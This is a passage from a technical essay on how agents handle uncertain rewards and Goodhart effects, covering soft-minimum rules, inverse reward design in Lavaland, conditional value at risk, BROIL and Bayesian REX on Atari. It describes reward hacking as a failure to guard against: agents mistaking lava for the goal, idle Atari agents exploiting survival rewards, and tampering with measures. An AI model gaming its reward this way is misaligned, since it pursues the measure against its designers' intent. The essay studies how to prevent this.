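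They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, under which the agent first secures an acceptable level on the side-effects objective and then pursues the task. The agents had to carry bottles without leaving any on the ground, go through doors and close them, and push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. The table gives scores after 5,000 training episodes, averaged over 100 repetitions, on a measure the agents never saw.

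| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Box pushing | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA clearly beat the plain sum where side effects were permanent or easy to ignore, and performed about as well as the sum when the agent could pick up dropped bottles. It learned faster than the threshold rule on three of the four tasks. But it mostly failed at box pushing, where the agent has to take a longer route to avoid trapping the box. If every run ended with either the safe score of 40 or the bad score of −4, only 19 of the 100 SFELLA runs were safe.

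The results depended heavily on the scale of the rewards. When the researchers multiplied the side-effects signal by 10, SFELLA solved the box task every time. When they divided it by 100, SFELLA's score for breakable bottles fell from 36 to 7, well below the plain sum's. The threshold rule had an advantage at the original scale because its designers had tuned it for that scale.

Another environment closely resembles Armstrong's row of squares. An agent needs both food and drink, which are at opposite ends with an empty square between them. It settles at one end with a plain sum but visits both with the transformed rewards. After the researchers added a square with gold, an agent using the exponential rule largely ignored it, even when the gold was worth 16 times as much as the food. It spent 40 of its last 5,000 turns on the gold square, compared with 258 for SFELLA. An exponential soft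 minimum gives the agent almost no reason to improve an objective that is already doing well.

Smith and colleagues hoped balancing several objectives would also reduce Goodhart effects, but they say they did not test this. Their agents also knew both objectives, and both were genuine, whereas an agent with several candidate rewards may be balancing the true reward against mistaken ones.

### Building the caution into the average

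In 2021 Armstrong returned to the dispute with a more general argument. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* says that anyone who prefers a minimum must have some reason to expect it to work better. If, for example, the average would risk some disaster, we can work out how bad the disaster would be and what we would give up to avoid it, and include that in the candidate rewards. The improved average then avoids the disaster and can still weigh it against other things.

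This argument applies fully to the soft minimum, because an option has the highest soft minimum exactly when it has the highest average of −exp(−βRᵢ). An agent that maximises a soft minimum is therefore maximising an average of the candidate rewards, after each has been transformed so that losses count for more.

Armstrong's example has three groups of variables, and the agent knows how many in each group matter but not which ones. In the first group, the variables that matter are valuable and add to the total. In the second, they are necessary, so the total drops to zero if any of them goes negative. In the third, they are disastrous, with a penalty that grows exponentially as they fall.

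Suppose the second group has a trillion trillion variables and only one is necessary. An averaging agent expects to lose a trillion-trillionth of the total value if it lets one go negative, so it will accept that for a modest gain elsewhere. A worst-case agent acts as if every variable were necessary and never risks letting one go negative. If one already has, the worst-case agent will give up almost all the other value for a minuscule chance of restoring that variable.

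Armstrong concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since he designed the average with care and then took a minimum over the same functions. A more careful minimum would use the same knowledge about trade-offs, but he thinks it would resemble a good average. He says the general claim is not fully proven.

I think the argument is right about what an ideal designer could do, but it says less about designers who cannot supply the numbers.

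For the clutter robot, changing C's −20 to −40 is enough to make the average favour clearing only the familiar items, but someone has to know that −40 is closer to the truth. The worst-case robot sweeps whether the figure is −20, −40 or −2,000, so misjudging the size of the loss does not change what it does.

Armstrong allows that people may be so bad at writing down their trade-offs that a crude minimum is safer in practice. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, similarly argue that an agent could in theory learn how to combine human values but might need an impractical amount of data. They prefer to fix the general shape of the combining rule, such as an exponential penalty for violations, and let the agent learn the details.

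### Which Goodhart effects each rule reduces

An average works best against regressional Goodhart, where choosing the highest proxy score also selects for error. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Option X has a proxy score of 4 and an error variance of 3, so its expected true value is 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1. Option Y has a proxy score of 3 and an error variance of 1, so its expected true value is 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. An agent that knows these variances chooses Y, and the true value it gets matches its estimate on average.

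The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, shows that this holds in general if the agent's beliefs are ideal. In one of the group's simulations, the size of the error varied randomly between actions. The highest proxy scores came mostly from actions with large errors, and the best action had a moderate score.

If the agent's beliefs are mistaken, the problem returns, because its estimated average is a proxy for the ideal one and the agent optimises it just as hard. The group calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent could try to model the errors in its own beliefs, but that would only create a third level. The group still hopes that averaging leaves a smaller gap than an unexamined proxy does.

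If the true reward is among the candidates, an option's true score can never be below its minimum, whatever the candidates' probabilities. Giving the agent more options never lowers the best available minimum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies how optimising an ordinary proxy past a critical point lowers the true reward. A worst-case agent can also lose true value as its options grow, for example by giving up an option with a minimum of 1 and a true score of 10 for one where both are 2. But its true score never falls below the best minimum it started with.

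The minimum is more useful than the average against extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads into unfamiliar territory, because one candidate's low score for a harmful outcome can't be offset by high scores from the others. One commenter on Demski's post noted that the true reward need not be among the candidates, as long as everything it would rule out gets a low score from at least one of them. If every candidate leaves out the same thing, neither the minimum nor the average protects it.

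Both rules can help with causal Goodhart, where the agent raises a measure without producing what the measure is supposed to indicate. Suppose a school's candidate rewards are test scores and the quality of classroom work. Good teaching raises both, while altering the test papers raises only test scores. Altering the papers can still be worthwhile under the average if it takes little enough effort, but it raises the minimum only if test scores are the lower of the two. Neither rule works against an agent that can tamper with both measures.

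Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest case for the argument in Armstrong's 2021 post. A commenter on the post described a driver who must cross ground where an opponent has laid landmines, trying to hit the vehicle. The driver knows how many mines there are but cannot predict where they are. The commenter suggested planning against the worst distribution of mines, much as a worst-case agent would.

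With two roads and one mine, however, each road has the same worst case, so a minimum over the roads does not help the driver choose. Tossing a coin helps, because it limits the chance of hitting the mine to one half wherever the opponent puts it. Demski made the same point in 2019, arguing that adversarial Goodhart calls for randomisation, as in a quantilizer. A driver who averages over a 50–50 belief about where the mine is rates the roads equally, so he has no reason to toss the coin. If he then always takes the left road, the opponent can learn to mine it.

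## Inverse reward design and the robot that meets lava

An agent that averages over candidate rewards needs a probability for each one, and the examples so far assumed those probabilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot could infer them from a reward function that a designer has written by hand. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, given the environment the designer had in mind. It then plans for the worst case among candidates sampled from the resulting posterior.

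"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice's terrain detector has never encountered. The detector produces a meaningless reading, so the written reward for driving over lava is arbitrary, and a robot that takes it literally may drive in.

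But Alice could have written the same reward whether she dreaded lava or didn't mind it, because the environment she was thinking of had no lava. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to distrust the written reward when it meets lava.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The rewards in the paper are weighted sums of features, as in the CoinRun example. The vector φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along a route ξ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward with weights w gives the route a total of wᵀφ(ξ). The true weights are w*, the weights Alice writes down are w̃, and the training environment is M̃.

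The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it would serve her in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average of the feature totals when the robot follows w̃ in M̃, so w*ᵀφ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. The number β, which is unrelated to the β of the soft minimum, sets how good a reward designer the robot assumes Alice to be. When β is 0, she is equally likely to write any available reward, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. As β grows, she comes closer to always writing the best one.

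Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. The normalising constant Z̃(w) is the integral of exp(β wᵀφ̃) over every reward Alice could have written, so it measures how well all the alternatives would have done if w were the true reward. The reward Alice wrote is strong evidence for w only if most alternatives would have done worse under w.

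Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target, one over four dirt cells and the other over two grass cells. Alice can write one of two rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. If her true reward is −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6. With β = 1, the probability of her choice is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If her true reward for grass is instead −1 per cell, the grass route is worth −2 and the probability of her choice falls to 0.12. With equal priors on these two true rewards, the robot therefore assigns a probability of 88% to the one that gives −3 for grass. With β = 5, that probability would be more than 99.99%.

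Neither the reward Alice wrote nor the alternative leads to a route that crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the total reward of either route. Her choice is therefore equally probable whether that weight is −100, 0 or +100. If the prior treats the weights for lava and grass as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava don't change, however good a designer Alice is.

### Two approximations of the normalising constant

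Computing Z̃(w) exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. The researchers tried two approximations.

The first samples some alternative rewards and works out the robot's feature totals φᵢ in training under each. In the conference version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the result as

Ẑ(w) = exp(wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ),

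where φ_w contains the feature totals from optimising w itself. They added this first term because it helped in practice. The printed formula has no β in it, which looks like a slip.

The second approximation integrates over routes instead of rewards:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This uses the normalising constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then learns from that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

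Dividing by the constant also removes an irrelevant difference between candidates. If a candidate gives every training route 10 extra points, exp(β wᵀφ̃) grows by a factor of exp(10β). The exact constant and the second approximation grow by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. The researchers' worst-case planning is still affected by such extra points, which causes trouble later.

### Lavaland

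The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four terrains: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment had four versions.

| Test | What the robot senses | What is new after training |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The lava indicator is active for the first time |
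| Reward hacking | Indicators for dirt, grass and target from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | Lava produces numbers from an unfamiliar distribution |
| Classifier features | A classifier's guess of dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no category for lava |

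The reward-hacking test has the same structure as CoinRun. Both sensors agree throughout training, so training provides no evidence about which one the reward should depend on. A robot that relies on the wrong sensor will mistake lava for the target. A robot that plans for the worst case heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

The last two tests are harder because the robot has no direct indicator for lava. The designer's intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and lava had no score. In the raw-observation test, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier-feature test, they attached the three scores to the classifier's output.

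*Inverse Reward Design* measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared its method with a robot that followed the written reward literally. The paper shows these shares only as bars, on an axis that runs to 40% for the first two tests and 80% for the other two. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than the literal robot. It avoided lava reliably when it had terrain indicators, and the results with raw observations were similar.

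Every method did much worse with classifier features. The literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as the target. Inference also became harder, because the classifier's labels are a non-linear function of the observations, while the candidate rewards were linear.

These results show that the method can work in a small world, but no human designer took part. The researchers drew the written reward at random in the first two tests and fixed it themselves in the others. They also chose their planning method by comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking tests, so success on raw observations is better evidence that the approach generalises than success on those two tests. In the NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one referee asked for a real-world task with a reward from a human, and another asked what to do about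 the prior.

The prior alone determines the robot's beliefs about lava. It must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward, which is the realisability assumption again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably cannot represent what Alice wants, so no amount of inference would find it.

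### Why the average discards the uncertainty

The simplest way to use the posterior is to maximise the expected reward. With linear rewards, the expected score of a route is Σ pᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ), which equals (Σ pᵢwᵢ)ᵀφ(ξ). The robot therefore behaves as if it were certain the average weights were correct. If lava is equally likely to have a weight of −10 or +10, its average weight is 0, and the robot treats it like harmless ground.

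That calculation depends on a symmetrical prior. If lava is equally likely to be worth −100 or +10, the average is −45 and an averaging robot avoids it too. Armstrong argues for building caution into the candidate rewards in this way, which works here if the designer knows that unfamiliar terrain is more likely to be disastrous than wonderful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead build caution into the planning.

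Their robot draws a set of weights from the posterior and applies the worst-case rule to that set:

maximise over ξ: min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ).

Sampling makes the rule less extreme than a true minimum. In the clutter example, candidate C has a probability of 0.1, so ten samples miss it 35% of the time. When that happens, the robot considers only A and B and clears everything. With 100 samples, it would almost never miss C. But if C had a probability of one in a million, 100 samples would include it only about once in 10,000 attempts. The number of samples therefore implicitly sets how cautious the robot is, whereas averaging over a fixed worst share of the posterior makes the level of caution explicit.

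### One minimum per route or one per step

The robot can take the minimum once for the whole route, as above, or separately at every step:

maximise over ξ: Σₜ min over i of wᵢᵀφ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. The second rule is more conservative because a different candidate can supply the worst score at each step.

Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of sand and one of ice, both unfamiliar. One sampled reward gives sand −6 and ice +2, and the other gives sand +2 and ice −6. The alternative is a detour over eight dirt cells at −1 each.

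| Route | First sample | Second sample | Minimum per route | Sum of minimums per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand and ice | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Dirt detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The robot chooses the shortcut when it takes the minimum over the sampled rewards once for each route. When it takes the minimum at each step instead, it chooses the detour, even though both sampled rewards rank the detour lower. This happens because the per-step minimum counts both sand and ice as terrible, a combination found in neither sample.

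Yet the per-step rule was substantially more robust in the researchers' preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because a limited sample represents the posterior poorly. The per-route rule accounts for every danger on a route only if a single sample penalises all of them, whereas the per-step rule can rely on a different sample for each danger.

The difference can be large. Suppose each sample has an independent 10% chance of penalising each of five unfamiliar terrains. Among 50 samples, the chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one of them is about 97%, while the chance that at least one of them penalises all five terrains is about 0.05%. The per-step rule also gives each state a fixed score, so the robot can use ordinary planning methods. Because the per-route rule has no fixed scores, it needs a more specialised technique based on linear programming.

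### The zero-point problem

In the clutter robot example, the worst-case choice can depend heavily on a candidate's zero point. Candidate C scores the four options −20, 0, 2 and 0. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change C's preferences between the options, but it does change the minimum scores that the worst-case choice compares.

| Option | Minimum, original scores | Minimum, 20 added to C | Minimum, 30 added to C |
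|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | −20 | 0 | **8** |
| Clear familiar items only | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| Sweep only | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 added to all of C's scores, the robot switches from sweeping to clearing the familiar items. With 30 added, it clears everything, including the objects to which C assigns a high value. Under C, clearing everything still scores 22 points lower than sweeping, but C's scores are now too high to be the minimum for any option.

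Since a reward learned from choices or behaviour usually has no natural zero, this makes the raw worst-case rule unusable. The remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* is to subtract a reference score from each candidate before taking the minimum. If someone adds 20 to all of C's scores, C's reference score rises by 20 as well and the two cancel. The researchers compared three references:

- **The initial state:** every candidate gives the robot's starting state a score of 0, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.
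- **Training behaviour:** every candidate gives a score of 0 to the average features the robot would have met by following the written reward in training, so the robot tends to do something similar.
- **All available routes:** the reference is log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ, which is high if a candidate offers high rewards on many routes. When one route is far better than the rest, this is close to the candidate's best possible score.

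The clutter table can illustrate all three references. Doing nothing corresponds to the initial state, and clearing only the familiar items most closely matches training behaviour. For the third reference, the four options represent all the available routes.

| Option | Minimum relative to doing nothing | Minimum relative to clearing familiar items | Minimum relative to all options |
|---|---|---|---|
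| Clear everything | −20 | −20 | −22.2 |
| Clear familiar items only | 0 | **0** | **−4.0** |
| Sweep only | **2** | −4 | −8.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −6 | −10.0 |

Doing nothing already scored 0 under every candidate in the original table, so the robot swept. With either of the other references, the robot acts as a sensible cleaner would.

However, a reference that is one of the options has a strong advantage. Its relative score is 0 under every candidate, so another option can win only if it is better than the reference under all of them. If we used clearing everything as the reference, the robot would choose it, because A and B rank the other three options lower. Choosing a reference therefore amounts to choosing a default action, much as Armstrong's mixture needed a fallback.

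Training behaviour was the best reference in Lavaland. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually still find a route like those it took in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. Training behaviour would be a poor reference where repeating it is impossible or harmful, and the initial state would be equally poor for a robot that has stopped on a railway crossing.

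### What later researchers kept

Whatever reference it uses, a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, because its training provides no evidence about either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem. They also wanted a better model of designers' mistakes, because theirs doesn't account for a designer who errs in the same direction every time.

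The idea that a written reward is evidence lasted better than the worst-case planner. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers one common reward from all of them. This was faster and easier than writing a single reward to cover all the environments, and it gave better solutions. It worked best when the separate environments posed simpler design problems.

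*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) kept the observation model but had the designer choose repeatedly from small sets of rewards. The method could also infer non-linear true rewards from linear ones. It performed better in new environments than the original inference, but the robot planned with the posterior mean, so its remaining uncertainty about the reward did not make it more cautious.

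*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, presents inverse reward design alongside methods for changing a system's incentives over time. It also argues that a system that is uncertain about what people want has an incentive to seek their supervision. This use of the posterior does not depend on worst-case planning.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) later compared two cautious planning methods in a small grid world. One used the lowest reward for each state across 10 or 100 samples, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward. A multiple of 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty. But while the robot was still unsure of the reward, its safe routes earned much less than those of a robot that used the average alone. In some cases it stayed near the start,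 a failure Liampas calls "blindness to success". With a large enough variance penalty, a robot could prefer an action it was sure was harmful to a good one with an uncertain reward.

Subtracting the variance does not solve the zero-point problem either. With the original clutter scores, clearing the familiar items narrowly beats sweeping, by 2.01 to 2. If we add 20 to C's scores, the candidates' scores for clearing everything become much closer together, so the robot clears everything instead.

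More recent theory still separates the written reward from an unknown true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as a random variable and has the agent optimise a proxy for it. But it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the robot needs to know which environment the designer was thinking of so it can tell that Alice's reward is good evidence about grass and no evidence about lava.

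## Planning for the worst share of a reward posterior

A designer can set a robot's caution by choosing a share of the reward posterior, such as the worst 10%, and having the robot maximise its average score over that share. The robot's caution then depends on the chosen share rather than on the number of sampled rewards. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the CVaR approaches the minimum score.

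### Value at risk and the tail average

Suppose a robot scores an option under every candidate reward and orders the scores from worst to best, with each score taking up a share equal to its candidate's probability. The value at risk (VaR) for a tail share τ is the score where the worst τ ends. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score within that worst share.

In the clutter example, clearing everything scores −20 under C (probability 0.1), 8 under B (0.3) and 10 under A (0.6). The worst 20% consists of all of C and a third of B. The VaR is therefore 8, while the CVaR is (0.1 × (−20) + 0.1 × 8)/0.2 = −6. The VaR would still be 8 if C's score were −2,000, so a robot that maximised VaR at this tail share would clear everything however bad that was under C.

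| Option | Average | CVaR, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | **6.4** | 1.0 | −6.0 | −20 |
| Clear familiar items only | 5.1 | **3.75** | **2.5** | 0 |
| Sweep only | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises CVaR clears only the familiar items for any tail share between 16.7% and 67.5%. With a smaller share it sweeps, and with a larger one it clears everything. Doubling every score leaves these thresholds unchanged, whereas a soft minimum would need a new β. But CVaR has the same zero-point problem as the worst-case rule.

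Rockafellar and Uryasev published a convenient formula for CVaR in 2000:

CVaR = maximum over t of t − (1/τ) E[(t − X)₊].

X is the option's score under a candidate drawn from the posterior, and (t − X)₊ is the shortfall below t, or zero if there is none. Raising t by one point adds 1 through the first term and subtracts P(X < t)/τ through the second, so the total rises until the probability of scoring below t reaches τ. With τ = 0.4, the formula for clearing everything gives −20 at t = −20 and 8 − (0.1 × 28)/0.4 = 1 at t = 8, which is the figure in the table. The formula works even when the tail ends partway through a candidate's probability, as it often does with a posterior made of separate samples. CVaR also equals a minimum over probability distributions, which links it to economists' rules for ambiguity.

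If an option's scores are normally distributed across the posterior, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst 5% average about μ − 2.06σ. A soft minimum instead subtracts a multiple of σ² from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the soft minimum for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's comparisons. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in this derivation a stronger penalty means a smaller deduction for uncertainty about the reward. For posteriors that are not normal, the paper suggests quantile-based rules, which would be closer to VaR.

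### An uncertain reward is different from bad luck

Each score in the clutter table is an average over the possible outcomes in the room. If the robot has a 1% chance of breaking a vase, and a candidate reward deducts 100 points for a broken vase, the expected loss under that candidate is 1 point, the same as a certain loss of 1 point. CVaR over rewards is then computed from the candidates under which the average outcome is worst.

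Much risk-averse reinforcement learning instead assumes one reward and plans for the unluckiest outcomes, so an agent can guard against bad luck while pursuing the wrong goal. Over a thousand rooms, a robot's bad luck tends to even out, but the wrong reward may lead it to throw out something valuable in every room.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR in this other sense, in a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average reward over the worst share of a model's responses. The same learned reward scores every response, so a mistake in that reward also distorts this average.

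Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who flips some of the human preference labels. Their bound on the value lost during learning has one term for ordinary statistical error, proportional to 1/√τ, and another for the corrupted labels, proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. Their algorithm is cautious about bad luck but plans optimistically when it is unsure of the reward, whereas a robot facing unfamiliar objects should plan cautiously when it is unsure of the reward.

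### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied CVaR to a posterior over rewards. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ runs from 0 (only the tail counts) to 1 (only the average counts). They kept the average because an agent that considers only the tail can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. For the clutter robot with a tail share of 10%, any λ between about 0.39 and 0.94 leads it to clear only the familiar items.

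For environments with a manageable number of states, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Instead of searching over policies directly, it searches over frequencies u(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The programme has four parts:

1. **Scores.** The policy's score under candidate i is vᵢ = Σ rᵢ(s, a) u(s, a), which is linear in the frequencies.
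2. **Consistency.** The agent can only act in a state as often as it gets there, so Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′). Here p₀ gives the starting probabilities, P the chances of moving between states, and γ the discount on later times.
3. **The tail.** Each candidate gets a shortfall variable zᵢ, which must be at least t − vᵢ and at least 0. The programme then maximises λ Σ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ)(t − (1/τ) Σ pᵢzᵢ), which is the BROIL objective with the formula for CVaR written out.
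4. **The policy.** In state s, the agent takes action a with probability u(s, a)/Σₐ′ u(s, a′).

Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Their first experiment concerned a factory that can replace machine parts at a high cost or let the machines age. Ageing is cheap on average but very expensive under some candidates. The researchers drew 2,000 candidates from a prior and used the worst 1% as the tail. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and replaced them at random in two of the younger states. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail and only slightly worsened the average.

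Randomising can help here because it spreads the losses across candidate rewards that penalise different actions. BROIL does not penalise the randomness itself, since it averages the return under each candidate over chance before computing the tail risk across candidates.

### Comparing the policy with a demonstrator

A second version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's score from the policy's score under each candidate reward and applies the same objective to the differences. The subtraction removes the zero-point problem, as the reference scores do in inverse reward design.

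Suppose the clutter robot's demonstrator cleared only the familiar items. If the robot does the same, it scores 0 under every candidate. Clearing everything scores 4, 3 and −20 under A, B and C, and sweeping scores −4, −3 and 2. The robot now clears only the familiar items at every tail share below 67.5%, including the small shares at which it previously swept.

The two versions also behaved differently in a grid world with red and white cells. One demonstration showed a route to the exit that avoided red, but it didn't show how bad red was or what to do from the far corner. With λ = 0, the ordinary version took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also be bad and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The version measured against the demonstrator avoided red. A policy that is cautious in one sense may therefore look reckless to someone with a different baseline.

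### Training larger agents

The linear programme needs a list of states and a model of how actions change them. PG-BROIL, introduced by Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, needs neither. It improves a policy in small steps. At each step the agent tries out its current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward, and finds which rewards lie in the tail. It then adjusts the policy to do better under all the sampled rewards, with extra weight on those in the tail.

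Each candidate outside the tail is weighted by its probability times λ, and each one in the tail by its probability times λ + (1 − λ)/τ. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a candidate in the tail counts 11 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The agent can reuse the same trial runs for every candidate, so evaluating them all takes more computation but no additional runs.

Javed and colleagues first tested a robot that could cut through a grey area on its way to a goal. Crossing the area was worth 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot went straight through when λ was high and took a longer route when λ was low. With λ = 0, however, it did worse than with λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. They attribute this to unstable training, which they think occurs because candidates switch abruptly into and out of the tail.

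In the next experiment, a robot learned to collect rubbish from three comparisons between demonstrations. The comparisons did not settle whether the reward was for collecting rubbish or for staying in the white area where the rubbish lay. An agent that maximised the posterior mean collected 1.6 pieces on average, and PG-BROIL collected 8.4. The mean reward gave the two features roughly equal weight, so the first agent could score quite well by staying in the white area. Many candidate rewards penalised that area, so PG-BROIL's objective favoured collecting rubbish as well. RAIL, which applies CVaR to unlucky outcomes under a single reward, collected 1.1 pieces.

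In another test, which resembled Lavaland, a robot arm had to reach a target without any evidence about a region that sometimes lay in the way. The posterior weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, but the sampled mean happened to be positive, so an agent following the mean spent 13.5 steps there on average. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target.

The result on the rubbish task used a λ of 0.8, and a strong result on the Atari game *Boxing* used 0.3. Each was the best value tried for that task. A designer who does not know the true reward could not choose λ by checking which value earned the most of it. The arm experiment used only three training runs per method, and its results varied a lot.

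### Bounding the loss of a policy

Posterior samples can also show how bad an existing policy might be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's loss under a reward as the value of the best policy for that reward minus the policy's own value. Doubling the reward would double this loss, so they require the absolute values of each candidate reward's weights to sum to 1.

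Their method infers the posterior from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. It then computes the policy's loss under each sampled reward and sorts the losses. To estimate the loss that 95% of the posterior stays below, one could read off the value 95% of the way up the list. Since a limited sample might put that value too low, the method moves a little further up, to position

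k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

where N is the number of samples, α is 0.95, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in the estimate. With 495 samples, it takes the 478th loss instead of the 471st.

In 200 random grid worlds, this bound was at or above the true loss 98% of the time. It exceeded the true loss by about 0.94 on average with one demonstration and by 0.13 with nine. An earlier theoretical bound gave 142.59 with one demonstration, although the loss in these worlds cannot exceed 10. That bound would fall to 0.94 only with 23,146 demonstrations.

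The researchers also compared three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. Their worst-case bound covers every reward with weights of the permitted size, no matter how unlikely the demonstration makes that reward.

| Driving policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% VaR bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
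| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound rated the safe driver as the most dangerous. The demonstrator had used all three lanes, so the safe driver did very badly under a reward that severely penalised the right lane. The demonstration gave little support to such a reward, and the VaR bound ranked the policies correctly. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later used the same kind of bound to choose which questions to ask a demonstrator.

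### Learning from preferences on Atari

Inferring a posterior from demonstrations usually means solving a planning problem for every reward considered. For an Atari game, that would take more than ten hours of training per sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided the planning by learning from rankings of recorded games. Their method, Bayesian REX, assumes that recording j ranks above recording i with probability

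exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))),

where R is the total reward along a recording. Computing this only requires adding up rewards. A neural network first learned 64 features of the screen, and the method then kept the features fixed and sampled their weights. With 12 recordings, and so 66 comparisons, it drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop.

Agents trained on the mean reward scored higher on average than the best recording in all five games tested. However, the rankings came from the actual game scores, so they contained none of the mistakes a human ranker might make.

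The researchers also used the posterior to look for policies that exploited the learned reward. Many learned rewards add a small amount for every moment of survival, and in some games an agent can survive for a very long time by doing nothing. The table compares such idle agents with partly trained ones by the mean and 5th percentile of their predicted returns, where the 5th percentile is the VaR for a tail share of 5%.

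| Game | Agent | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| *Beam Rider* | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| *Breakout* | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| *Breakout* | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
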